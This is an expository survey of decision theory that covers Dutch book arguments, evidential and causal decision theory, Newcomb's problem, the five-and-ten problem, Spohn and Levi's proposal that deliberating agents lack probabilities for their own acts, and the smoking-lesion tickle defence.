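# Constraints beyond probabilistic coherence for agents that reason about their own choices

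## What coherence requires, and what it leaves open about one's own choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of it treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent may be 90 per cent confident of rain and 30 per cent confident that the train will run late. Philosophers call an agent coherent when its degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, as they ought to.

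Probabilistic coherence constrains only how opinions fit together, so a person with one absurd opinion can satisfy it by adjusting the others to match. An absurd opinion about the weather rarely matters for long, because the weather doesn't depend on what anyone expects, and a bad forecaster finds out. Beliefs about one's own options are harder to correct, because the agent acts on them and then learns what came of the option it took, but often nothing about the ones it passed over. Since the 1970s, philosophers, game theorists and logicians have proposed further conditions on what an agent may believe about its own choices.

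### Degrees of belief as betting prices

P(A) is the agent's degree of belief in A. There are three probability axioms. No probability is below zero. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms is about betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". The argument treats degrees of belief as prices. An agent who believes A to degree q regards q dollars as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. In an example from the encyclopedia, an agent believes A to degree 0.51 and not-A to degree 0.51. It will pay $1.02 for the pair of tickets, which together pay exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss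 is called a Dutch book, and the Dutch book theorem states that any violation of the axioms permits one. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms.

An agent could refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. The Dutch book argument still holds if it is read as a point about evaluation. An incoherent agent considers each bet fair even though the bets together guarantee a loss, so something is wrong with its opinions even if it never bets. But this test only compares the agent's opinions with one another, not with the world.

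Choice needs one more notion, the probability of A on the supposition that E. The standard definition is a ratio:

P(A | E) = P(A & E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero.

This too has a betting version. A conditional bet on A given E pays $1 if both are true and nothing if E is true and A is false. If E is false, the buyer gets the money back. The fair price is P(A | E), which can be shown by building the conditional bet out of ordinary ones, as David Lewis did in an argument about how beliefs should change. Suppose P(E) = 0.5 and P(A & E) = 0.3, so the ratio P(A & E)/P(E) is 0.6. An agent can pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true, and another 30 cents for a ticket that pays 60 cents if E is false. Together, the tickets have the same payoffs as a conditional bet bought for 60 cents. If E is false, the agent gets the 60 cents back, and if E is true, the agent gets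 $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. An agent who priced the conditional bet at anything but 60 cents would therefore be open to a Dutch book.

The refund is harmless when E is tomorrow's weather. When E is "I take this option", the agent itself decides whether the bet stands.

### Two ways to score an act

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest conditional expectation, that is, the highest average utility on the supposition, treated as information, that one takes the act. Richard Jeffrey gave it its classic form in 1965. In the notation of the philosopher Brad Armendt, an act A with possible consequences C₁, C₂ and so on has the value

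V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) · V(A & Cᵢ).

The conditional probabilities in this formula measure how strongly the act indicates each consequence. Indicating is not the same as producing. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to motivate the rival rule, on which an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and hold fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that one replace P(Cᵢ | A) with the probability of the statement "if I did A, Cᵢ would come about". Lewis's own version of 1981 uses dependency hypotheses, complete accounts K₁, K₂ and so on of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now:

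U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ).

Here the weights P(Kᵢ) are the same for every act. The result is a counterfactual expectation, the average utility the agent thinks would follow if it took the act.

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case in which the two rules give different answers, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

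| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever act the agent takes. Taking one box then has a conditional expectation of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has one of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than about 50.05 per cent of the time. The causal theorist notes that the million is either already in place or not. If p is the probability that it is there, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

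People still disagree about who is right. Defenders of taking one box point out that agents who do so end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Both parties can be coherent, and can even share every degree of belief. They disagree about which number to maximise, and neither formula limits the probabilities that go into it.

### Acts the agent does not expect to take

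Jeffrey's formula divides by P(A), the act probability, where A is now one of the agent's own options. If the agent is certain it will not take A, then P(A) and P(A & Cᵢ) are both zero, and the ratio is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, presents this problem as its first example.

Such certainty can come from coherence itself. A common strengthening of the second axiom gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic agent that knows its own program and inputs can in principle compute what it will do, so a perfectly coherent one is already certain of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) likewise argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that, given an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every option but one has probability zero, so evidential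 reasoning cannot rank the options.

Betting gives no help at zero. The agent is certain of getting its money back on any bet conditional on A, so every price looks fair to it. There are more general definitions of conditional probability that apply to events of probability zero, and Dutch book theorems to go with them. But the standard one, due to Kolmogorov, fixes conditional probabilities only up to events of probability zero, and so a single option with that probability can still have any value at all. Lewis's causal formula at least involves no division by P(A). (The version of causal decision theory that Brian Skyrms published in 1980 has a conditional probability given the act inside it, and the problem comes back there.)

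Giving an act a small positive probability makes the ratio well defined but barely restricts its value. An agent can start with any story about what happens if it takes A, however implausible, give that story a total probability of 0.01, and spread the other 0.99 over what it believes about not taking A. These probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so they satisfy the axioms. A coherent agent can therefore have any conditional expectation for A within the range of possible payoffs.

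### The five and the ten

Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Both bills are genuine. The agent gives probability 0.99 to taking the five and getting $5. It puts the remaining 0.01 entirely on worlds in which it takes the ten and the ten proves worthless. Its conditional expectations are

E(money | five) = (0.99 × 5) / 0.99 = 5

E(money | ten) = (0.01 × 0) / 0.01 = 0

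and it takes the five.

A bystander who knows the ten is genuine cannot use bets to make the agent pay for its mistake. The agent gives probability zero to the ten being genuine if it takes it, so it will give away a ticket that pays $1,000 if the ten is genuine, on condition that it takes the ten. But the agent takes the five, which voids the ticket. Any other bet conditional on taking the ten is also refunded. The only bets that settle are those on the choice itself, and they turn out as the agent expected. If the choice recurs, the growing record of fives gives the agent grounds to raise its probability of taking the five from 0.99 towards 1, and it learns nothing about the ten.

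*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a technical post on evidential decision theory (EDT), describes the limiting case. An agent that is certain it will take the five gets a meaningless estimate for the ten and avoids the ten for that reason, so its prediction about itself turns out to be correct. The post calls this state extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the ten. This works because the agent conditions on a correct description of the situation, in which it gets $10 in every world where it takes the ten. In the example above, the ten has probability 0.01 and the estimate is still wrong, because the agent has a false description and no act probability can make it true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude more generally that uncertainty about one's own act makes the conditional expectations exist without making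 them reasonable.

Rarity also makes honest errors larger. Averaged over both acts, the agent expects $4.95. With a correct view of the ten, it would expect $5.05. The definition divides this ten-cent difference by 0.01, the probability of taking the ten, so the agent is wrong about the ten by $10. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay on whether agents should try acts merely to learn about them, cites a theorem that the errors of computationally limited estimators also grow as the probability of the condition shrinks.

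An agent can come to choose the $5 in other ways. In *5 and 10*, the agent reasons that it always picks the larger sum, so if it chose the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum. Agents that choose by searching for formal proofs can reach the same choice by logic alone.

### An untested belief and a true correlation

We can't tell from the numbers 5 and 0 alone what is wrong with the agent, because the example leaves out what the agent thinks about the ten in the worlds where it takes the five. Here are two ways to fill that in.

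| World | Counterfeit agent | Cosmic-ray agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes five, ten would be worth $10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Takes five, ten would be worth nothing | 0.99 | 0 |
| Takes ten, ten is worth $10 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes ten, ten is worth nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Conditional expectation of the ten | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual expectation of the ten | $0 | $9.90 |

One agent believes the ten is a forgery whatever it does. This belief is false, and the agent has never checked it. The other agent knows that the bill is good and that it takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, after which money is no use to it. Soares and Fallenstein, and later Demski and Garrabrant, use cosmic rays in this way. The second agent's belief about when it takes the ten is true, given how it behaves. But the agent treats this belief as information about the consequences of taking the ten, when it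 describes what could make the agent take it.

Both agents have a misleading conditional, but they need different remedies. A single look at the ten would correct the counterfeit agent's belief, whereas the cosmic-ray agent could study every past case in which it took the ten and find damage each time. Switching to Lewis's formula for causal decision theory would help only the cosmic-ray agent. It would multiply $10 by the 0.99 probability that its circuits are sound, get $9.90, and take the ten. The counterfeit agent would value the ten at zero under either formula and keep taking the five. Abandoning evidential decision theory therefore solves only part of the problem, because an untested belief can mislead a causal theorist too.

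Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, Evidential Blackmail, that involves no false belief or rare accident. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this arrangement. The agent can then correctly reason that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so an evidential agent pays.

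But paying does not affect the scandal, and an agent that pays receives the message in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal because it is disposed to pay. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that refuses receives the message only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

It is harder to say whether a true correlation of this kind is always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is also correlated with finding the million because both depend on whatever disposes the agent to choose as it does, and people who take one box regard that correlation as an excellent reason to do so. Few of them would regard the correlation between smoking and cancer as an excellent reason not to smoke in the standard medical case, where a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Anyone who wants a rule against misleading correlations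 has to say which of these cases the rule covers.

### Beliefs a further criterion should leave alone

Plenty of odd beliefs about untaken acts do no harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who is sure to take $10 over $5 and who thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief is silly, but the person still gets $10. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post about betting against causal decision theory (CDT), gives a similar example with numbers. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. If the agent goes right only when hit, its conditional expectation of going right is −1,010 and its counterfactual expectation is −10. The conditional expectation is too low by 1,000, but the agent is still correct to go left.

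Some other untested beliefs are worth keeping. *Musings on Exploration* lists acts that nobody should try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. A pilot who has never flown downward near the ground gives that act a tiny probability and a terrible conditional expectation, and every bet conditional on it is refunded. The counterfeit agent has the same kind of probabilities and expectations for its present choice, so a criterion that rejects that agent but accepts the pilot must use something else, such as the agent's other knowledge. The pilot knows about gravity and other people's crashes. The essay predicts that evidence of this sort would expose most imaginary dangers. A commenter doubts this, because a situation can seem safe until the irreversible choice arrives.

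Constraints on correlations between acts and outcomes need the same care. A student who expects to pass if she studies and to fail if she doesn't treats studying and passing as correlated, and she is right to, because studying helps her pass. A constraint that ruled out all such correlations would remove her reason to study. Ruling out only those that don't arise from the act's effects would preserve that reason, but it would also settle Newcomb's problem in favour of taking two boxes without argument.

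## From 1977: the proposal that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its own acts

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that an agent should have no act probabilities, not even zero, for the options it is choosing among. Such an agent can't reason badly from an opinion on whether it will take the ten, because it has no such opinion. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, reached the same view by a different argument and gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both thought that bets on one's own choice reveal no beliefs and that a theory of choice has no use for act probabilities. They weren't trying to correct an agent that mistrusts good banknotes.

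### Two versions of the ban

Spohn's principle is that a decision model, a formal description of what an agent believes and wants, should contain no probability for anything the agent can do or not do as it pleases. He added that probably anyone would find the opposite absurd. Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he does not.

Levi first argued that if an agent is certain it won't take an act, the act is no longer one of its options, even if nothing would prevent it and the agent thinks it would be the better act. A diner who is certain she won't order red wine is not choosing between red and white, although the waiter would bring her either. Levi credits Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the further claim that she should have no probability for either wine while she is deciding.

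Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak thesis from a strong one. His weak thesis says that a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1, and his strong thesis says that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but corrects the weak one, because having probability zero is not the same as being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet other sequences could still occur. Levi's own weak thesis is that the agent must regard each option as something that might happen, given everything it is certain of. (He also points out that the agent is certain to take one option or another, so the whole list does have probability 1.)

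Levi's weak thesis has an odd result for the agent that is certain it will take the $5 bill. On his view, the agent has only one option, so it isn't misjudging the $10 bill, even though a bystander would say it could have taken the $10.

Both theses cover only the present choice. Levi lets an agent predict its later choices, and Rabinowicz shows why it may need to. In his example, the first player in a game can stop it, which gives both players 9. If the first player continues, the second can stop the game, which gives both 0. If the second player also continues, the first chooses between 0 for both and 10 for both. The first player should pass up the 9 only if it expects to choose the 10 later.

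But the ban also spreads beyond the agent's acts. Suppose E is any event whose probability differs according to whether the agent does A. The probability axioms then give

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Anyone who has the three probabilities on the right therefore also has an act probability. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he assigns probability 0.3 to her being worried, he also assigns 0.3 to going to Iraq. The ban on act probabilities therefore also prevents him from assigning any probability to her being worried while he deliberates.

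### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's first argument is that when an agent bets on its own acts, the ratio of a ticket's price to its prize is not what matters to it. If degrees of belief are betting prices, an agent with probabilities for those acts should care about that ratio.

Suppose white wine is worth $4 more than red to the diner, and someone offers her tickets that pay if she orders red. One ticket costs $10 and pays $15. If she buys it and orders red, she makes $5 on the ticket and gives up $4 worth of enjoyment, so she is $1 better off. Another ticket costs $4 and pays $6. Its gain of $2 doesn't make up for the worse wine, so she declines it and orders white. Both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so if she bet according to a fixed probability of ordering red, she would buy both or neither. She would even accept some bets at worse odds than ones she refuses. She would pay $90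 for a ticket that pays $95, but not $1 for a ticket that pays $4, because the first gain is $5 and the second is only $3.

She cares about the net gain plus the value of the act itself. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for ordering red, and so no probability for it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain the result through Ramsey's theory, which infers an agent's beliefs from the gambles she accepts. They compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches. The settings reveal what she believes about everything except the settings themselves, because a bet on a switch is just a reward for setting it one way.

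Rabinowicz objects that the argument needs the diner to be certain she will order red if she buys the ticket. Suppose she thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that she will. Compared with ordering white and not betting, the $10 ticket leaves her $1 better off if she orders red and $10 worse off if she doesn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −$1.20. She needs to be at least 10/11 sure that she'll order red for the ticket to be worth buying. For the $90 ticket, which has the same net gain, she needs to be at least 90/91 sure, so the price matters again once she has doubts.

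The agent could be certain if she were certain of her own rationality. But if she could also work out which act was best, she would be certain that she would not do the others, which the weak thesis forbids. Spohn would presumably not want to argue against act probabilities in a way that requires the agent to have extreme ones.

Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by requiring only that the diner think it likely that she will follow through. Before the offer she will probably order white, and after it she will probably buy the ticket and order red, so the offer changes the probability it was meant to measure. The same would be true of an act planned for next week, but Levi does not want to include such acts, and including them would go against common sense. One could test beliefs about next week with an imaginary bet that the agent forgets immediately after making it, but a present choice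 leaves no time to forget.

Rabinowicz accepts this version as a proof that deliberating agents have no betting rates for their options, but denies that they therefore have no probabilities for them. Hájek gives an example without deliberation. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. The bet would change his confidence, but that hardly shows that he had none beforehand. James Joyce, who defended act probabilities against Levi in 2002, likewise says that such probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent.

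An agent's probabilities for its own acts could in principle be measured. Rabinowicz asks the agent to commit itself to a bet on its own act without knowing whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Suppose the agent gives the act probability 0.7 and the ticket pays $1 if the agent performs the act. At a price of 60 cents, buying has an expected gain of 10 cents and selling an expected loss of 10 cents, so a cautious agent that looks at the worse case declines. The only price at which neither side has an expected loss is 70 cents. This method works only if the agent has no idea which side it will get, since any hint would give it a motive to do the act or avoid it. The method also depends on the agent's rule for choosing under such ignorance, and an agent following the rule Levi favours would reject the commitment.

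The betting argument therefore depends on defining probability as a betting rate. Liu and Price accept that the ban holds within Ramsey's theory, but add that the theory is easy to extend so that the ban no longer holds.

### Levi's argument that rational choice would rule nothing out

Levi uses bets too, but he treats the bet and the act as one decision. Suppose the diner can spend p dollars on a ticket that pays $1 if she orders white. She then has four options.

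| Combined option | Value compared with red and no ticket |
|---|---|
| Buy the ticket, order white | 4 + 1 − p |
| No ticket, order white | 4 |
| Buy the ticket, order red | −p |
| No ticket, order red | 0 |

The first option is best at any price below $1 and ties for best at exactly $1, so her fair price for a $1 ticket is $1. If fair prices are probabilities, she is certain to order white, and by Levi's weak thesis red is no longer an option. The same argument applies to every choice between a better and a worse act, so the only options an agent ever has are the best ones, and a rule such as "choose the act with the highest expected utility" never excludes anything. Levi thinks a rule of rational choice must sometimes exclude something, so he gives up act probabilities.

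Rabinowicz replies that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order white wine doesn't show that she is willing to buy the ticket. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve. Levi answers that no such doubt arises in his example, because buying the ticket and ordering white wine is a single option that the diner can choose. If she considers the ticket on its own, without control over the wine, she isn't deliberating about the wine and may assign any probability she likes to ordering white.

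Levi is right about the package, but if she chooses the ticket and the wine together, the $1 price shows only that she prefers white. Levi agrees that the price doesn't reveal a degree of belief, and says his argument always depended on equating probabilities with betting rates. He also denies that act probabilities are incoherent. He says an agent may have them, but they are useless if they don't determine expected values. His case then rests on Spohn's other argument, that act probabilities serve no purpose.

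Hájek also finds faults unrelated to bets in the argument. Rational agents needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, since the evidence seldom supports so much confidence. Even an agent that is certain it will choose the best act may need time to work out which act is best, and until then the others remain possible. And if the diner likes both wines equally, she may toss a fair coin, which gives each wine probability one half without making her choice empty.

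*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026), a draft for the Aristotelian Society, casts doubt on Levi's claim that certainty removes an option, although it doesn't discuss Levi. It is about the Kantian idea that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints. In one of its cases, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that she will, and she trusts the friend enough to become certain of it herself before she has decided. Her certainty doesn't stop her from working through her reasons and coming to decide to adopt.

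Levi would have to say that she lost the option of refusing before she had made up her mind. Hieronymi says that believing one's decision will make no difference removes the choice. A person with a 30 per cent chance of a fatal genetic illness that nothing can prevent has nothing to decide, although the outcome is uncertain. By contrast, the adoption is certain but still depends on the decision. Hieronymi's test of what counts as an option seems better than Levi's, and Levi's argument about empty rules fails without his own test.

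Hieronymi's "happy cases" are those in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Five-and-ten agents would also think they were in a happy case, because they predict that they will take the five and think the five is better. So agreement between prediction and judgement doesn't show that the judgement is sound.

### Do act probabilities have a use?

In Spohn's second argument, an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Its preferences among acts depend on what it thinks each act would bring about and how much it wants those results. Nobody could therefore work out its act probabilities from its choices or preferences, so a decision model shouldn't contain them.

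Leonard Savage's classical theory gives probabilities to states of the world and none to acts, but evidential decision theory in Jeffrey's original form needs act probabilities because it divides by them. Rabinowicz adds that even useless probabilities would do no harm. Someone who had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today still has it, and it's unclear why she should discard the conclusion. He also thinks that act probabilities help an agent decide how long to consider each option, since a seemingly unattractive one that it will probably reject deserves little thought. And in some problems, an agent's growing confidence that it will do one thing gives it a reason to do another, which is the starting point for models of deliberation with changing act probabilities. Spohn told Rabinowicz that such uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that he doesn't consider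 decision theory to be one.

Joyce agrees with much of what Spohn says. He considers it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and he wants act probabilities, which he describes as "a kind of epiphenomena", kept out of the calculation of an act's value. But he thinks we need them to explain action, because an agent's beliefs about what it will decide help to cause what it does. An agent that controls an act is also certain to do it if it decides to, so a probability for the decision gives it a probability for the act.

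Game theorists also use probabilities for an agent's own acts. Robert Aumann's 1987 defence of correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate using signals, gives all the players one shared probability distribution over everyone's moves, including each player's own. Rabinowicz admits that he doesn't know whether results like this can be preserved without such probabilities. He is less worried about giving up the assumption that all players know they are all rational, which conflicts with the weak thesis if each player can work out what rationality requires. For a single simultaneous choice, he suggests, it is usually enough for each player to believe that the others are rational.

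Spohn's argument is sound for a theory like Savage's and supports leaving act probabilities out of it, but it doesn't show that an agent must not have them. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. Savage's theory has no use for how much an agent would like a particular event the agent can't affect, such as rain, yet people still have preferences about the weather.

### What a deliberating agent can know about itself

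If the ban holds, an agent's probability for an act disappears when it starts to deliberate and returns once it has decided. Hájek objects that evidence causes neither change. He also imagines reading a full description of someone facing a choice, forming an opinion about what they will do, and then discovering that he is the person described. It would be strange if this discovery made his opinion vanish. A deliberating agent usually has more evidence than an onlooker, because it can notice which way it is leaning.

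Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the ban, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden working out what it means. It would be misleading to say she is 75 per cent sure, and she has no new figure yet. Deliberation is updating too, so an agent that is still deliberating may lack a probability for its own act in the same way. But on this defence an agent that could think instantly would have no gap, and Liu and Price want a reason that doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks.

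Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Moran calls this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather. Similarly, you answer a question about what you are about to do by considering what to do, and once you have decided, you know the answer. Liu and Price imagine a guest house owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question has no separate answer. To treat it as a request for a forecast, the guest would have to stop deciding and study himself as he might study a stranger.

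Defenders of the proposal therefore keep a narrower claim than the strong thesis. An agent may remember an earlier probability for its act, or form one from a half-made decision, but while deciding it can't treat what it will do as a question to be settled by evidence. The agent's phone could still forecast its breakfast from past orders, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, because the phone isn't responsible for the choice. Hájek reports that Price has also suggested a middle position, in which deliberating agents do have act probabilities, but these are muted and don't guide the decision. Hájek counts this as a retreat from the ban on act probabilities.

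According to Liu and Price, Joyce already accepts the core of the ban. In 2007 he proposed the evidential autonomy thesis, on which someone who is deliberating and thinks of her choice as free may set aside her earlier evidence about what she will do. His reason is that beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. If the diner becomes sure that she is deciding on white, she is deciding on white, and the belief supplies its own evidence. Ramsey would say that she forms an intention first and a belief about what she will do only afterwards, whereas Joyce counts the belief as part of the intention. Liu and Price think the two differ largely over the word "belief", since on both accounts deliberation displaces ordinary evidence.

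They are probably right about the role of evidence. But Joyce's agent, unlike Ramsey's, has a number that obeys the probability axioms and can be used in calculations, which makes a difference to causal decision theory.

### Testing the ban on the misleading conditionals

Under the ban, the agent that believes the ten is a forgery gives up its probabilities of 0.99 for taking the five and 0.01 for taking the ten. It still expects nothing if it takes the ten and $5 if it takes the five, because the strong thesis covers only unconditional act probabilities. Ramsey thought it evident that an agent can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p, when p is up to the agent. Spohn himself suggested saving evidential decision theory this way. The theory then has to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios.

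The proposal removes the 0/0, since an agent with no act probabilities can't have one equal to zero, but it doesn't make the conditional expectations reasonable. Rabinowicz suggests that an incomplete set of probabilities should at least be possible to complete without breaking the axioms. The forgery agent meets this condition, because assigning each act probability one half and multiplying by what the agent expects from each gives a coherent result. The agent still values the ten at zero and takes the five.

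The ban also doesn't change the evidential verdict in Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent knows how accurate the predictor is for each act. Levi objects that the problem usually specifies the probability of each act given each prediction instead. To reverse these, the agent needs a probability for each prediction. If the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing is 0.6, and either prediction is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent's probability for taking one box is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, which the ban forbids. Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. His objection doesn't apply when the agent already knows the predictor's accuracy for each act.

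The ban is a bigger problem for causal decision theory. In the earlier example, where the agent takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, Lewis's formula corrected the misleading conditional by using the agent's 0.99 probability that its circuits are sound. But the agent believes that it takes the ten exactly when it has been hit, so its 0.01 probability of a hit is also its probability of taking the ten, and the ban forbids both. This leaves the misleading conditional uncorrected. The causal theorist can still settle this case by arguing that the ten is at least as good whether or not the circuits are sound, but no such argument is available when different acts are best in different states. Levi doesn't mind this result, since he thinks the ban counts against both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's version of the evidential theory.

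Evidential autonomy alone doesn't help the cosmic-ray agent. Suppose the agent uses its freedom to raise its probability of taking the ten to 0.5. If it keeps its other beliefs, it must also assign probability 0.5 to having been hit by a cosmic ray, and no agent is free to decide that.

Price had proposed something stronger in 1993, in a passage that Joyce quotes and calls basically right: agents treat their free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except the acts' effects. This is a constraint on the conditional probabilities themselves. The cosmic-ray agent would have to give a hit the same probability, say 0.01, whichever bill it takes. It would then expect $9.90 from the ten and $4.95 from the five, and take the ten. In Newcomb's problem the same rule makes the prediction independent of the choice, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The forgery agent already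 thinks the ten is worthless whichever bill it takes. It satisfies Price's condition and goes on taking the five. (In 1999 Haim Gaifman derived the ban on act probabilities from a more general principle against circular reasoning about choices.)

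## The 1980s: self-knowledge and ratifiability as conditions on belief about one's acts

Price's condition requires an agent to treat its acts as independent of everything they don't affect. A decade earlier, the philosopher Ellery Eells had argued that an agent that knew itself well enough would do this anyway, and that evidential decision theory would then agree with causal decision theory. Richard Jeffrey, who wanted a theory of choice without causal notions, proposed instead that an agent should make only decisions that would still look best once it had made them. Eells and Jeffrey, unlike Spohn and Levi, let the agent assign probabilities to its own acts.

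### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless. Some people are born with a lesion that causes cancer and usually an urge to smoke as well, so cancer is more common among smokers. Suppose 20 per cent of people have the lesion. Of these, 90 per cent have the urge, and so do 10 per cent of everyone else. People with the urge smoke with probability 0.8, and people without it smoke with probability 0.1. A thousand typical people then divide up as follows.

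| | With the lesion | Without it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smokers | 146 | 136 | 52% |
| All abstainers | 54 | 664 | 8% |
| Smokers with the urge | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| Abstainers with the urge | 36 | 16 | 69% |

Suppose smoking has a utility of 10, cancer has a utility of −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. An evidential agent that knows only the first two rows expects 10 − 52 = −42 from smoking and −8 from abstaining, so it abstains, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. If the agent notices that it has the urge, the last two rows apply. The probability of the lesion is now 0.69 whether or not it smokes, so it expects −59 from smoking and −69 from abstaining, and it smokes.

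Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. An agent with such a tickle learns nothing more about the box from its own choice. Few real decisions come with a tickle, but Eells thought they all come with a "metatickle", a proposition T that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. If a hidden cause C can influence the act A only by way of those beliefs and desires, then

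P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A & T) = P(C | T). An agent that is certain of T therefore gets no evidence about C from what it does.

The argument depends on C having no other way to influence the act. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve, so that among those with the urge, 90 per cent of people with the lesion smoke and only 50 per cent of people without it do. Among people with the urge, 80 per cent of smokers and 31 per cent of abstainers then have the lesion, so the evidential agent abstains again. A cause might also influence the act by changing the agent's decision rule. Khan quotes Eells's answer that the agent will believe its training and general make-up swamp any such influence. That may be true of a lesion, but Newcomb's predictor could well base its prediction on the agent's decision rule.

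*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) models a stricter version of the story, in which the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking and therefore which of two decision procedures it runs. An agent that could tell which procedure it was running would know before it chose whether it had the lesion.

### How much an agent has to know about itself

Most people can't read their own motives that well. Suppose the agent has to go by a feeling that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the urge is there. Among people who feel an urge, 64 per cent of the smokers have the lesion and 19 per cent of the abstainers do, so the evidential agent abstains. With these payoffs, the gap between the two rates has to fall below 10 percentage points before the agent will smoke. The gap is 13 points if the feeling is right 98 per cent of the time, and 7 points if it is right 99 per cent of the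 time. The defence therefore needs nearly perfect introspection even in this simple case. Eells himself thought it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents.

An agent can also know too much about its own choice to compare its options. If it can work out from its beliefs, desires and decision rule that it will smoke, the conditional expectation of abstaining is again 0/0. This problem doesn't arise with the numbers above, but only because people with the urge still abstain a fifth of the time.

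Eells later suggested that deliberation could produce the independence. The agent calculates which act is better, notices which act it is leaning toward, treats that as new information and calculates again, until its acts are no longer evidence of anything they don't cause. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants this and describes a case in which the agent still does the wrong thing.

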